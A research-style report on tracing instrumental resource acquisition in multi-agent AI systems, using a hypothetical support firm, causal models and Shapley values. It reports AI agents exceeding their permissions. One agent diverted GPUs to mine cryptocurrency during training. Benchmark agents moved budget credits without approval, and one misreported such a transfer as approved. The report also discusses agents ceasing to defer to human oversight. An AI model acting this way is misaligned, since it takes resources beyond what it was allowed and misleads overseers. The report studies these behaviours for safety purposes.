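# Tracing Instrumental Behavior in Multi-Agent AI Systems to Its Source

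## Instrumental behavior in a group of AI agents and its possible sources

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it, usually to reach a goal that a person has set. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, while the software around it runs the searches, edits the files and returns the results to the model. Companies have begun to deploy several agents together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a central agent, the orchestrator, divides a job into parts, assigns each part to a specialized agent and combines the results. These specialized agents, called subagents, generally do not see the whole job.

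Instrumental behavior means acquiring or protecting something because it helps with a further goal. When a single agent does this, it is fairly clear where to look for the cause. But a group of agents may end up with more money, computing power or access than its job requires even if no agent in it does anything unusual. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

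### An invented support firm

A hypothetical firm uses four agents, all running the same language model, to answer customers' questions for an online shop. The firm gives one agent, the orchestrator, the goal of resolving each week's tickets within a day of arrival, as cheaply as possible. The orchestrator passes refunds to one subagent, technical faults to another and complaints to a third. Any of the four agents can ask an automatic approval system for a larger compute budget (more processing time) or for permissions, such as reading the order database or changing customer accounts.

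A run is one week of tickets. The software keeps a trace of each run, which records the messages, the written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The agents also get feedback, meaning any signal that rates their work or changes how they act later. This includes a score for closed tickets, a granted request, and any training the company gives the model on past weeks.

Suppose the company runs the firm under tight limits and finds that 100 units of compute and read access to two databases are enough to handle a week's tickets. It then simulates 200 weeks without those limits. In 60 of them, the firm ends with more than it needed, often 150 units of compute and a standing permission to alter accounts. The measured outcome is the share of runs that end with such an excess, here 30 percent.

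This is organization-level behavior because the count covers what the whole firm holds, regardless of what any agent intended. It also doesn't measure whether anyone broke a rule, since the approval system may have granted every request. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) take a similar precaution in *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark for single agents. Their software checks the final state of files and accounts, and their label for the behavior describes a type of action without attributing a cause. The 60 runs therefore show only an excess, and whether it is instrumental behavior depends on why the firm acquired it.

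### Four routes to the same excess

On the planning explanation, some agent represents the whole goal and works out that the resource would help achieve it. The orchestrator reads the ticket history, finds that every sale brings a surge of questions, and concludes that spare compute now will help it meet the one-day deadline later. It requests 50 extra units and keeps them. It also obtains permission to change accounts, because waiting for a human to confirm refunds is the slowest step. The trace may include all of this reasoning, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues treat written reasoning as evidence that can be overturned, since it may not match the process that produced the action.

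The decomposition explanation holds that the excess arises from how the orchestrator splits the task, without any agent deriving it from the whole goal. Suppose the orchestrator keeps 10 units, gives each of three subagents 30, and tells each to make sure its queue never stalls. Each subagent asks for a margin of 15 units, which is reasonable for a queue of varying length. The margins total 45 units, but one shared reserve of 15 would have been enough because the three queues rarely peak in the same week. Each subagent also requests account access when a ticket requires it, and no agent is assigned to return it. A subagent may still reason about its own queue, even cunningly. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that must keep products in stock splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 to stay under a $10,000 approval threshold. The agent is planning, in a sense, but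 for a local target, and its plan hurts the company's overall profit.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something close to this mechanism in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 consulting and software tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents running the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the groups scored higher on business goals and lower on adherence to ethical guidelines. In the transcripts, constraints tended to be lost when the manager agent did not write them into a sub-task. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without raising the concerns that agents with broader roles raised. An instruction to keep costs low could be lost in the same way. The study measured ethics and business success but not the resources agents held, and its account of the mechanism comes from a qualitative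 reading of transcripts. It therefore makes the decomposition explanation plausible but does not show how often a lost constraint leads to surplus compute.

Under the feedback explanation, training, scores, or responses during the run reinforce the behavior. Suppose the company rates each week by tickets closed per hour and trains the shared model on the best-rated weeks. If the agents closed tickets faster in weeks when one of them happened to request extra compute, training makes such requests more frequent. Eventually the agents request extra compute at the start of even quiet weeks, and nothing in the trace connects the request to a deadline. Feedback can also reinforce the behavior within a single week. The approval system grants a request, the queue shrinks, and the orchestrator sends back an approving status message. With that exchange still in its input, the subagent asks again.

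*Let It Flow (2025)*, which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, reports a possible example of instrumental behavior. During reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded actions more likely, an agent diverted graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for mining, and the task did not require it. The paper calls such events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under this kind of optimization. Because the mining occurred during training, it is consistent with the feedback explanation, but confirming that explanation would require showing that the mining or the steps that led to it increased the reward. Calling the mining "instrumental" also assumes that it served a further goal.

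The four agents also run on the same model, which may be disposed to ask for more than it needs, whatever its role. If so, every agent added to the firm will also ask for too much, and a property of the model will look like a property of the organization. Reid and colleagues describe the general hazard as monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models share biases and can all fail on the same input, so their agreement is falsely reassuring.

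Detecting a shared disposition requires a single-agent baseline, in which one agent does the entire job alone with the same model, tickets, tools and approval system. If 30 percent of its runs end with an excess too, dividing the job among four agents has added nothing to the rate, and queues and margins are not needed to explain it. If only 5 percent do, most of the firm's rate depends on the group. The baseline is not conclusive, because a lone agent knows the whole goal and might plan its way to the excess. Running the same job on other models shows whether the rate depends on the model, though models also differ in how well they plan.

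Models seem to differ in disposition. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put ten models through seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, under eight conditions. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. In a task similar to the support firm's, a cloud service runs short of budget and the agent can move credits from another team without the required approval. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

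These rates are not evidence of a general tendency to acquire resources. The budget task was one of three that produced 73 of the 86 cases, but a task in which the agent could borrow a privileged account to get more computing quota was not among them. Across all tasks and models, blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37 out of 210. A model that behaves well when it has a permitted way to finish might therefore misbehave in a firm whose orchestrator assigns work that nobody can complete within the rules. The excess would then come from both the model and the division of work. This is conjecture, since the benchmark contained no groups of agents.

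### Instrumental convergence

Much of the interest in such excesses comes from the broader claim of instrumental convergence, that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Acquiring resources is one example, since matter, energy and computation can serve almost any project. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count again, provided that doing so had no drawback. Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile when they are hard to get or when rivals already hold what is available.

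Observing the support firm cannot test this claim, however often it ends with excess compute, because the firm has only one goal and compute is plainly useful for it. To test the claim, researchers would need to give the same firm other goals, such as translating product manuals, finding billing errors or cutting its own processing costs, and check whether the excess recurs. They would also need to vary whether the resource is useful, because a model that habitually requests too much would do so under every goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied usefulness within their tasks. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it did not help with the task. This supports a role for usefulness, but they note that behavior of this kind does not by itself confirm the thesis.

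Some empirical work uses "instrumental convergence" more loosely. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR (2026)* studies a training method that rewards answers a program can check. It uses a language model to judge whether a single response exhibits "instrumental convergence", meaning unrequested intermediate goals that serve the assigned one. In this report's terms, the judge detects instrumental behavior.

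Philosophers dispute how much of the general claim is true. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents care about several things at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Gallow similarly writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but trying to become one would take more time than the wealth is worth to him, and he might fail.

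Arguments that AI will disempower humanity depend on a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad contends that the leading defenses of this claim do not establish it. One defense starts from misalignment, the observation that training can leave an agent with goals its designers did not want. Thorstad grants that this happens but finds no example of the required severity, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He adds that language models understand moral limits, citing GPT-4o, which rejected the idea of giving people tumors for research when told to cure cancer as fast as possible. But what a model writes about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what an agent does with tools. In the *Instrumental Choices* runs, a Gemini model made an unauthorized credit transfer and then described it as approved by the finance department. This is far less severe than disempowering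 humanity, so the example does not undermine Thorstad's main conclusion.

The other defense is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a simple model of an agent moving between states, keeping options open tends to be optimal. If one region of the model contains a relabeled copy of every path in another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favor the first region as favor the second. Shutdown offers only one path, staying off, so in this sense most rewards favor avoiding it. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not in itself a reason to disempower anyone. He also imagines designers replacing the off-state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most rewards would then favor entering the network, so either the danger is easy to fix or counting is a poor guide to behavior.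 His deeper objection is that training might never produce agents with these shuffled rewards. A decent person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her does not help by luck, even though most rearrangements of that person's values among the four outcomes would favor one of the crimes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the thesis, though only within limits. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw favors no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of utilities and almost never leaves the agent indifferent to everything. In each position, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and at least one more, the agent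 is more likely to choose A than B. If B's set lies entirely in the interior of A's, so that A expands the options in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1. Money, energy and compute might expand options in this way, although Tarsney concedes that a resource useful for any end is an idealization.

The results do not cover choices that open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. At position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other three. At position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent content with every outcome but one prefers A, which guarantees a good result, while B gives a five-in-six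 chance of one. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, since one half is better than one third. Which preference is more common depends on the mix of agents. Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts more for an agent with a real prospect of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

The support firm has no such prospect, and its requests may take time or attract scrutiny. Gallow also draws desires at random but models decisions differently, and finds a tendency to keep later choices open but no tendency to acquire resources as such. The proofs also concern a single agent with one set of utilities, and under the decomposition explanation, the four agents do not act like such an agent. So the theory gives little reason to expect the excess in advance, and it cannot be used to determine which of the four routes produced the excess.

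### What to change

The company's remedy depends on the source of the excess requests. If they come from the orchestrator's planning, the company can change the orchestrator's instructions or revoke its right to make requests. If they come from three separate safety margins, those changes will not help, and the company has to state the budget limit in each assignment and make one agent responsible for the total and for handing permissions back. If scores reinforce the requests, the score has to penalize compute use, and a model already shaped by earlier training may need retraining. If the shared model over-requests in every role, the company needs to replace it or train it further, because rearranging the agents will not help much.

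Although the disposition to take the shortcut differed between models, the easiest remedy may be to change the instructions or the procedure. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran blocked-route tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was stuck.

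Shen and colleagues found the reverse in part of their study, where a new model reduced a problem that appeared only in groups. With Claude Opus 4.1, consulting groups scored 0.483 lower on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, but with its successor, Opus 4.5, the gap was only 0.045. The gap also fell in a hospital task about treating sepsis, from 0.154 to 0.007, but stayed at about 0.142 in a news-recommendation task. If resource excesses behave similarly, a company could remove some of them by changing either the model or the division of work, and calling either one "the source" would first require defining the term.

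## What it means to say that one component is the source

A component of the support firm is a source of the excess if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes how often the firm ends up with more than it needs. Holding everything else fixed is hard because agents respond to one another. For instance, an orchestrator that no longer knows the deadline will also write different assignments. Structural causal models are a way to state exactly what changes and what stays the same.

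### A causal model of the firm

A structural causal model consists of variables and rules for computing them from one another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous ones, whose values follow from the rules. In the support firm, the outside variables are the arrival of tickets and the randomness in the language model's output. Five inside variables are enough for now:

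- K is 1 if the orchestrator knows the week's overall goal and 0 if it does not.
- D is the written division of work.
- F is the feedback that reaches the agents.
- R is the set of requests they make.
- E is 1 if the firm ends the week with an excess and 0 if it does not.

The rules, called structural equations, run only from cause to effect. Requests produce the excess, but confiscating 50 units on Friday night would not undo the requests.

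An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. The notation do(K := 0) means taking the overall goal away from the orchestrator. This is different from looking at weeks in which the orchestrator happens not to mention the goal, because those may be quiet weeks when the firm would have asked for little anyway.

Halpern's definitions cover only models without loops, meaning that no variable can influence itself through others. Feedback is a loop, but giving each variable a date removes it. Monday's request affects Monday's approval, which affects Tuesday's request.

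### A test for each explanation

If the planning explanation is right, the excess should become rarer when the orchestrator no longer knows the overall goal. The test compares the rate of excess under do(K := 1, D := d) with the rate under do(K := 0, D := d), where d is the firm's usual division of work. To keep D fixed, an engineer gives both versions of the orchestrator the same assignments to send out. Suppose the rate falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. Then the orchestrator's knowledge of the goal raises the rate by 20 percentage points under the usual division.

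But holding the division of work fixed can hide part of what planning does. An orchestrator that plans around the deadline might write generous margins into the assignments to protect it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a natural intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have taken under some other change. The engineer can use one to measure this effect. The orchestrator keeps its goal but sends out the assignments that an orchestrator without the goal would have written. If the excess falls, the plan was causing at least part of it through the division of work.

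To test the decomposition explanation, the engineer changes the division D and leaves the orchestrator's knowledge unchanged. The revised division might have one shared reserve and one agent responsible for returning what is left over. Suppose the rate falls from 30 percent to 15. That drop alone doesn't establish the explanation, which also requires that no agent derive the excess from the whole goal. So the engineer has to check that the division still matters when no agent has that goal. If the rate is then 10 percent with the usual division and 5 percent with the revised one, the division still matters, but changing it lowers the rate by 5 points instead of 15.

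If the feedback explanation is right, the rate should fall when the engineer cuts F. For feedback within a run, the engineer could replace the approving status messages with neutral ones. Removing feedback that came during training requires running the firm on a copy of the model that never trained on the scores. If the rate stays at 30 percent, either the feedback has no effect or something else makes up for its absence.

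More than one explanation can pass its test. In the invented figures, the goal and the division both matter, and each matters more when the other is present.

### How one action spreads through a group

These tests concern rates over many weeks. A company with the trace from one bad week may want to know what would have happened that week if the orchestrator had not asked for 50 units on Monday. Halpern uses "type causality" for general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer" and "actual causality" for claims about a particular event.

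*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines how one different action would have changed a recorded run. At each step of the run, the agents choose actions based on the current state, and the next state depends on that state, their actions and chance.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. In the recorded run, the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. Because failure counts as 0 and success as 1, the total counterfactual effect of this change in action is 0.82.

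The different treatment acts on the patient's body, but it also changes what the clinician and the AI do at every later step. To separate the two routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds, each with the chance events that the recorded run makes likely:

- In the recorded world, the outcome is y.
- In the changed world, the clinician takes the different action and everything follows from it. The expected outcome is y_a.
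- In the mixed world, the original action stays in place, but all later actions are the ones that the agents would have taken in the changed world. The expected outcome is y_m.

The total counterfactual effect (TCFE) is y_a − y. The total agent-specific effect (ASE) is y_m − y, the part that passes through the agents' responses. The reverse state-specific effect (SSE_rev) is y_m − y_a, which shows what the outcome would lose or gain if the agents responded to the change but the state did not register it directly. The theorem is then

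TCFE = ASE − SSE_rev

The total effect equals the effect through the agents minus the effect of withholding the change from the environment, because y_m cancels out. In the sepsis case, the agent-specific effect is about 0.374 and the reverse state-specific effect is about −0.446. So 45.6 percent of the effect passes through the responses of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4 percent through the patient's state.

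The two parts need not add up to the total if the second is measured directly, by making the change and holding all later actions at what they were. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this in a grid world where two actors deliver colored objects on instructions from a language model. An actor incurs large penalties for crossing a colored area unless it carries an object of the same color. The researchers force one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and it then takes a different route. The penalties on a route depend on the object carried, so the effects of changing the route alone and changing the object alone do not sum to the effect of changing both.

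The split is most useful when the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose that in the bad week the orchestrator asked for 50 units on Monday and the firm ended with 150, where 100 would have been enough. Without that request, the three subagents' queues would have slowed down and each subagent would have asked for 15 units, so the firm would have ended with 145. In the mixed world, the orchestrator's request stands and the subagents also ask for their 45 units, which makes 195. The part through the agents is 195 − 150 = +45, the reverse part is 195 − 145 = +50, and the total effect of leaving out the request is 45 − 50 = −5. This small total makes the request look harmless even though it added 50 units, because other agents would have replaced nearly all of them. Percentages like those in the sepsis case would make no sense here, because the parts have opposite signs.

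This method does not isolate the effect of feedback. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat rewards as part of the state, which would also include an approving message from the firm's approval system. If a subagent reads the message and asks for more, the effect passes through an agent's response. If the approval system automatically raises a quota after each granted request, the effect passes through the environment, though this is also feedback. A large share for either the agents or the environment therefore doesn't show whether feedback played a strong role or none. The method also treats each agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as fixed. Training changes the policy, so the method assigns no share to feedback from past weeks, even if that feedback is why the agents ask for compute.

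### Joint causes and backup causes

Removing one component at a time, the obvious way to find a source, fails in two simple versions of the firm.

In the first version, the orchestrator requests 50 extra units because it has the goal and predicts a surge. The firm keeps them past the end of the week because the division of work makes no agent responsible for returning them. An engineer who removes the goal sees the excess disappear, because no agent requests the units, and blames planning. A colleague who instead changes only the division of work, making an agent responsible for returns, also sees the excess disappear and blames decomposition. Each has correctly identified a cause but wrongly attributed the whole effect to it.

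In the second version, the orchestrator's plan alone produces an excess of 50 units, and the subagents' separate margins alone produce an excess of 45. Because an excess remains after either removing the goal or pooling the margins, someone who tries one change at a time would conclude that neither component matters and might start to suspect the model. Counting the units held instead of the runs with an excess can help, since the firm holds 195 units with both components and 145 or 150 with one. This helps much less if the subagents ask only when the orchestrator has not, as in the bad week above.

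Halpern uses a forest fire to discuss the same two structures. If the fire needs both lightning and an arsonist's match, each passes the but-for test from law, because there would have been no fire without it. Neither passes if either one alone would have been enough to start the fire.

The but-for test has another well-known failure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle, yet her throw is clearly the cause. Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause handles this with three conditions:

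1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the cause would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. There is no similar fact we can hold fixed to make Billy's throw a cause. In the fire example, where the lightning and the match were each enough to start the fire, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

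Holding one agent's action fixed while changing another's is less convincing when agents watch and respond to each other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, moving the antidote there saves the victim, so Halpern's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

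Their alternative counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world, and it does not allow superfluous changes. They compared the definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for violations of these two requirements changed the agents' total degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method used to assign responsibility. The support firm would face the same problem if a subagent drew on whichever budget the company was not watching.

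### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Being a cause is all or nothing, but people also want to know how much each component contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

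Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent believes. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Responsibility is the more useful notion for repairing the support firm.

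The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among the components that produced it. Imagine adding the components one by one in every possible order. A component's value is its average contribution at the moment it joins. For a component i in a set of n components, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of the other components and v(S) is the outcome when only the components in S are present.

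In the earlier figures, the rate of excess was 30 percent with both the goal and the usual division, 10 percent with only the usual division, 15 percent with only the goal, and 5 percent with neither. Removing the goal from the full firm cuts the rate by 20 percentage points, and changing the division cuts it by 15. These cuts add up to 35 points, but the rate falls by only 25 when both changes are made. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging each component's effect with and without the other. Adding the goal raises the rate by 10 points without the usual division and by 20 with it, so the goal's Shapley value is 15 points. Adding the usual division raises the rate by 5 points without the goal and by 15 with it, so its Shapley value is 10 points, and the two values add up to 25. The remaining 5 percent occurs without either component and might come from the model.

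The Shapley value does not, however, separate the two simple versions of the firm:

| | Both components needed | Either component enough |
|---|---|---|
| Excess with neither | No | No |
| Excess with only one | No | Yes |
| Excess with both | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of removing one from the full firm | Excess disappears | No change |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
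| Repair | Change either one | Change both |

Equal Shapley values are fair in both versions, but they do not show the difference that matters for the repair. The degree of responsibility does, at least in these examples. It is safest to report the results for all four combinations, which a factorial experiment provides, and to treat any single score as a summary.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing component. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two cars that meet at an icy junction, and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. To calculate each car's share of responsibility, Mu and Najib compare groups of cars that keep their actual choices, and assume that any car outside the group does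 its best to avoid a crash. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither car brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, which add up to the 0.88 by which braking would have reduced the probability of a crash. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to prevent the crash, even though both drove the same way. The shares could change under a different assumption about the missing car. Likewise, taking the goal away from the orchestrator could mean giving it no goal, a vague one or an instruction to save compute, and each choice could yield a different share for planning.

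Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the part of an effect that passes through the agents. They let some agents respond to the changed action while the others repeat what they did in the recorded run, then average over all choices of which agents respond. They average because the agents' separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation, the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95 percent. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute nothing get nothing, equal contributors get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its own marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.

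These shares can mislead in a firm with an orchestrator. In the grid world, the language model that plans the deliveries reacted to the unexpected green object by sending the actor to a different destination. Yet the planner's share was zero, and the actor received all of the agents' part. The planner does not directly influence the grid, so the method credits the effect of its instructions to the actor that follows them. An orchestrator that only assigns tasks could also get a zero, even if every excessive request traced back to its assignments. Testing the orchestrator's role requires intervening on its knowledge or its messages.

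### Properties that belong to no single member

The second version of the firm had two sufficient components. When there are many more, each one's effect can be close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish and does so too. No fisherman could have made much difference alone, so a definition based on individual choices gives each a degree of blame close to 0, though the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. Its blame depends on how much a coordinated alternative would have lowered the risk and how difficult coordination would have been, so a group of fishermen with no common language would bear little blame. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame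 among its members.

A stronger view is that some properties of a group cannot be divided among its members. Hammond and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warning that a group might acquire dangerous goals or capabilities "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) quotes this warning and argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups. It gives two overlapping descriptions of a badly behaved swarm of agents. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may itself count as an agent that is less aligned than its members.

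A mathematical result gives the view some support. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study corrigibility, the property that an agent allows humans to oversee it and switch it off. Each agent in their model can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other two options. Waiting helps because the human knows the true payoffs and can block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. With normally distributed beliefs, a single agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where μ is the payoff it expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how erratically the human chooses. The agent therefore defers if it is unsure enough about the payoff.

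For several agents, Agrawal and colleagues also assume that there is one human overseer and that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and know one another's beliefs, which do not change. All agents receive the same payoff, though they may expect different ones. When two agents both act, the payoff depends only on what each action would have yielded alone. An agent is individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when all the others are off. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and every agent is willing to wait in every equilibrium.

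Two agents that meet the individual condition can fail the group condition. In the paper's example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and expects a payoff of 0.48 from it and −0.48 from the other agent's. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and each agent would wait if the other were off. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the payoff is 40 percent of the first campaign's plus 60 percent of the second's.

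Suppose both agents plan to wait. The first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching at once. The second then does better by launching too, with an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. The first still prefers to launch, because it expects −0.10 instead of the −0.18 it would get by waiting. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm.

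The result concerns deference to a human, not acquiring compute, and it comes from a stylized game without language models. For the support firm, it shows that testing each agent alone can miss how the group will behave. For example, every agent could wait for approval when it runs alone, then stop waiting once the agents share a budget.

A company may still be able to find and change a cause of the group's behavior, because it can intervene on the interactions between agents as well as on the agents themselves. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if payoffs add up, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. In the advertising example, giving each campaign its own budget would make the payoffs add up, and waiting would become the only such equilibrium, even with the same two agents holding the same beliefs. Someone can change the budget rule separately, so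 it passes the same test as any other component.

The agents' beliefs also pass the test. If each agent thought as highly of the other's campaign as of its own, it would prefer to wait when the other launched, and launching together would no longer be an equilibrium. The failure therefore resembles the first version of the firm, in which two components produce the behavior only together. No agent has the property by itself, but the property still depends on identifiable parts of the system.

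A communication link can be a component in the same sense. *Agent-Specific Effects*, by Triantafyllou and colleagues, describes an established way to switch off one connection in a causal model and leave the rest working. In the sepsis setting, the clinician reacts to an alternative recommendation from the AI, while the patient's outcome depends on the original. The comparison isolates the AI's influence on the clinician without removing either of them. In the support firm, an engineer could similarly show a subagent a different status message without changing its budget.

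The causal tests do not show whether the swarm as a whole is an agent. Someone who thinks it is can accept every result above and add that the group has a goal of its own. That claim would matter to the company if it led to a different prediction, for example that the group would find a new way to produce the same excess whenever someone blocked the old one. But independent backup causes would look much the same at first, as the orchestrator and the subagents did in the bad week.

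### What observation alone cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the available data and the chosen assumptions gives it the same value. Many of the quantities above are not identifiable from traces.

Suppose 200 recorded weeks show an excess mostly when the orchestrator has written about an approaching surge. The orchestrator may be reasoning from the surge to the request, or busy weeks may lead it to write about surges and also lead the subagents to ask for larger margins. If the record omits how busy each week was, both explanations fit the traces, but they give opposite predictions about what happens when the orchestrator loses its goal. Applying do(K := 0) to a random half of the weeks would distinguish them.

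Experiments can show how often an excess occurs with and without the goal, but they may not show whether the goal caused the excess in a particular week. Suppose the firm has an excess in half of all weeks, whether or not the orchestrator knows the goal. In one model that fits, a hidden coin decides each week's outcome and the goal has no effect. In another, the goal reverses the effect of the coin, so any week with the goal would have had the opposite outcome without it. The rates are the same in both models, but in the second the goal is decisive in every week it is present. More weeks of data could not distinguish the models, because each week happens only once, either with the goal or without it.

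Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the chance influences on different variables are independent of each other and that each variable satisfies noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means that a variable's possible values have a fixed order, and that for any given values of its other causes, a higher random draw never moves the variable down that order. Noise monotonicity excludes the model in which the goal reverses the coin. In their setting, some model with this property can reproduce any pattern of behavior, so assuming it does not worsen the fit, but observed behavior cannot confirm it either. The split of 45.6 and 54.4 percent in the sepsis case depends on noise monotonicity as well as on the simulated data.

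The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. When the data do not identify a counterfactual, they suggest computing bounds on its probability instead of a single estimate, though the parts might then no longer add up to the total effect. For the support firm's bad week, it might be possible to say only that the orchestrator's planning contributed between none and all of the excess, until someone can restart that week from the recorded state and change what the orchestrator knows.

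## Experiments that change which agents know the goal

Goal ablation extends the test of the planning explanation to every agent in the firm. An engineer removes or replaces what an agent knows about the overall goal, holds the rest of the system fixed, and compares how often the excess occurs with and without the change. No published study appears to have done this with a group of agents while measuring what they acquired. The closest evidence comes from experiments on single agents and from a few group experiments that varied other kinds of knowledge.

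### Four versions of the support firm

In the support firm, only the orchestrator knows that the aim is to resolve each week's tickets within a day of arrival, as cheaply as possible. The engineer adds three versions: one in which all four agents know the aim, one in which only the subagents do, and one in which none of them do. The engineer also removes any mention of the deadline from the assignments, and keeps them the same in every version, along with the model, tools, tickets and approval system.

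The explanations then predict different rates of excess:

| Who knows the goal | If the orchestrator's planning causes the excess | If a subagent's planning for the whole goal causes it | If no agent derives it from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | High | High | High |
| Only the orchestrator | High | Low | High |
| Only the subagents | Low | High | High |
| No one | Low | Low | High |

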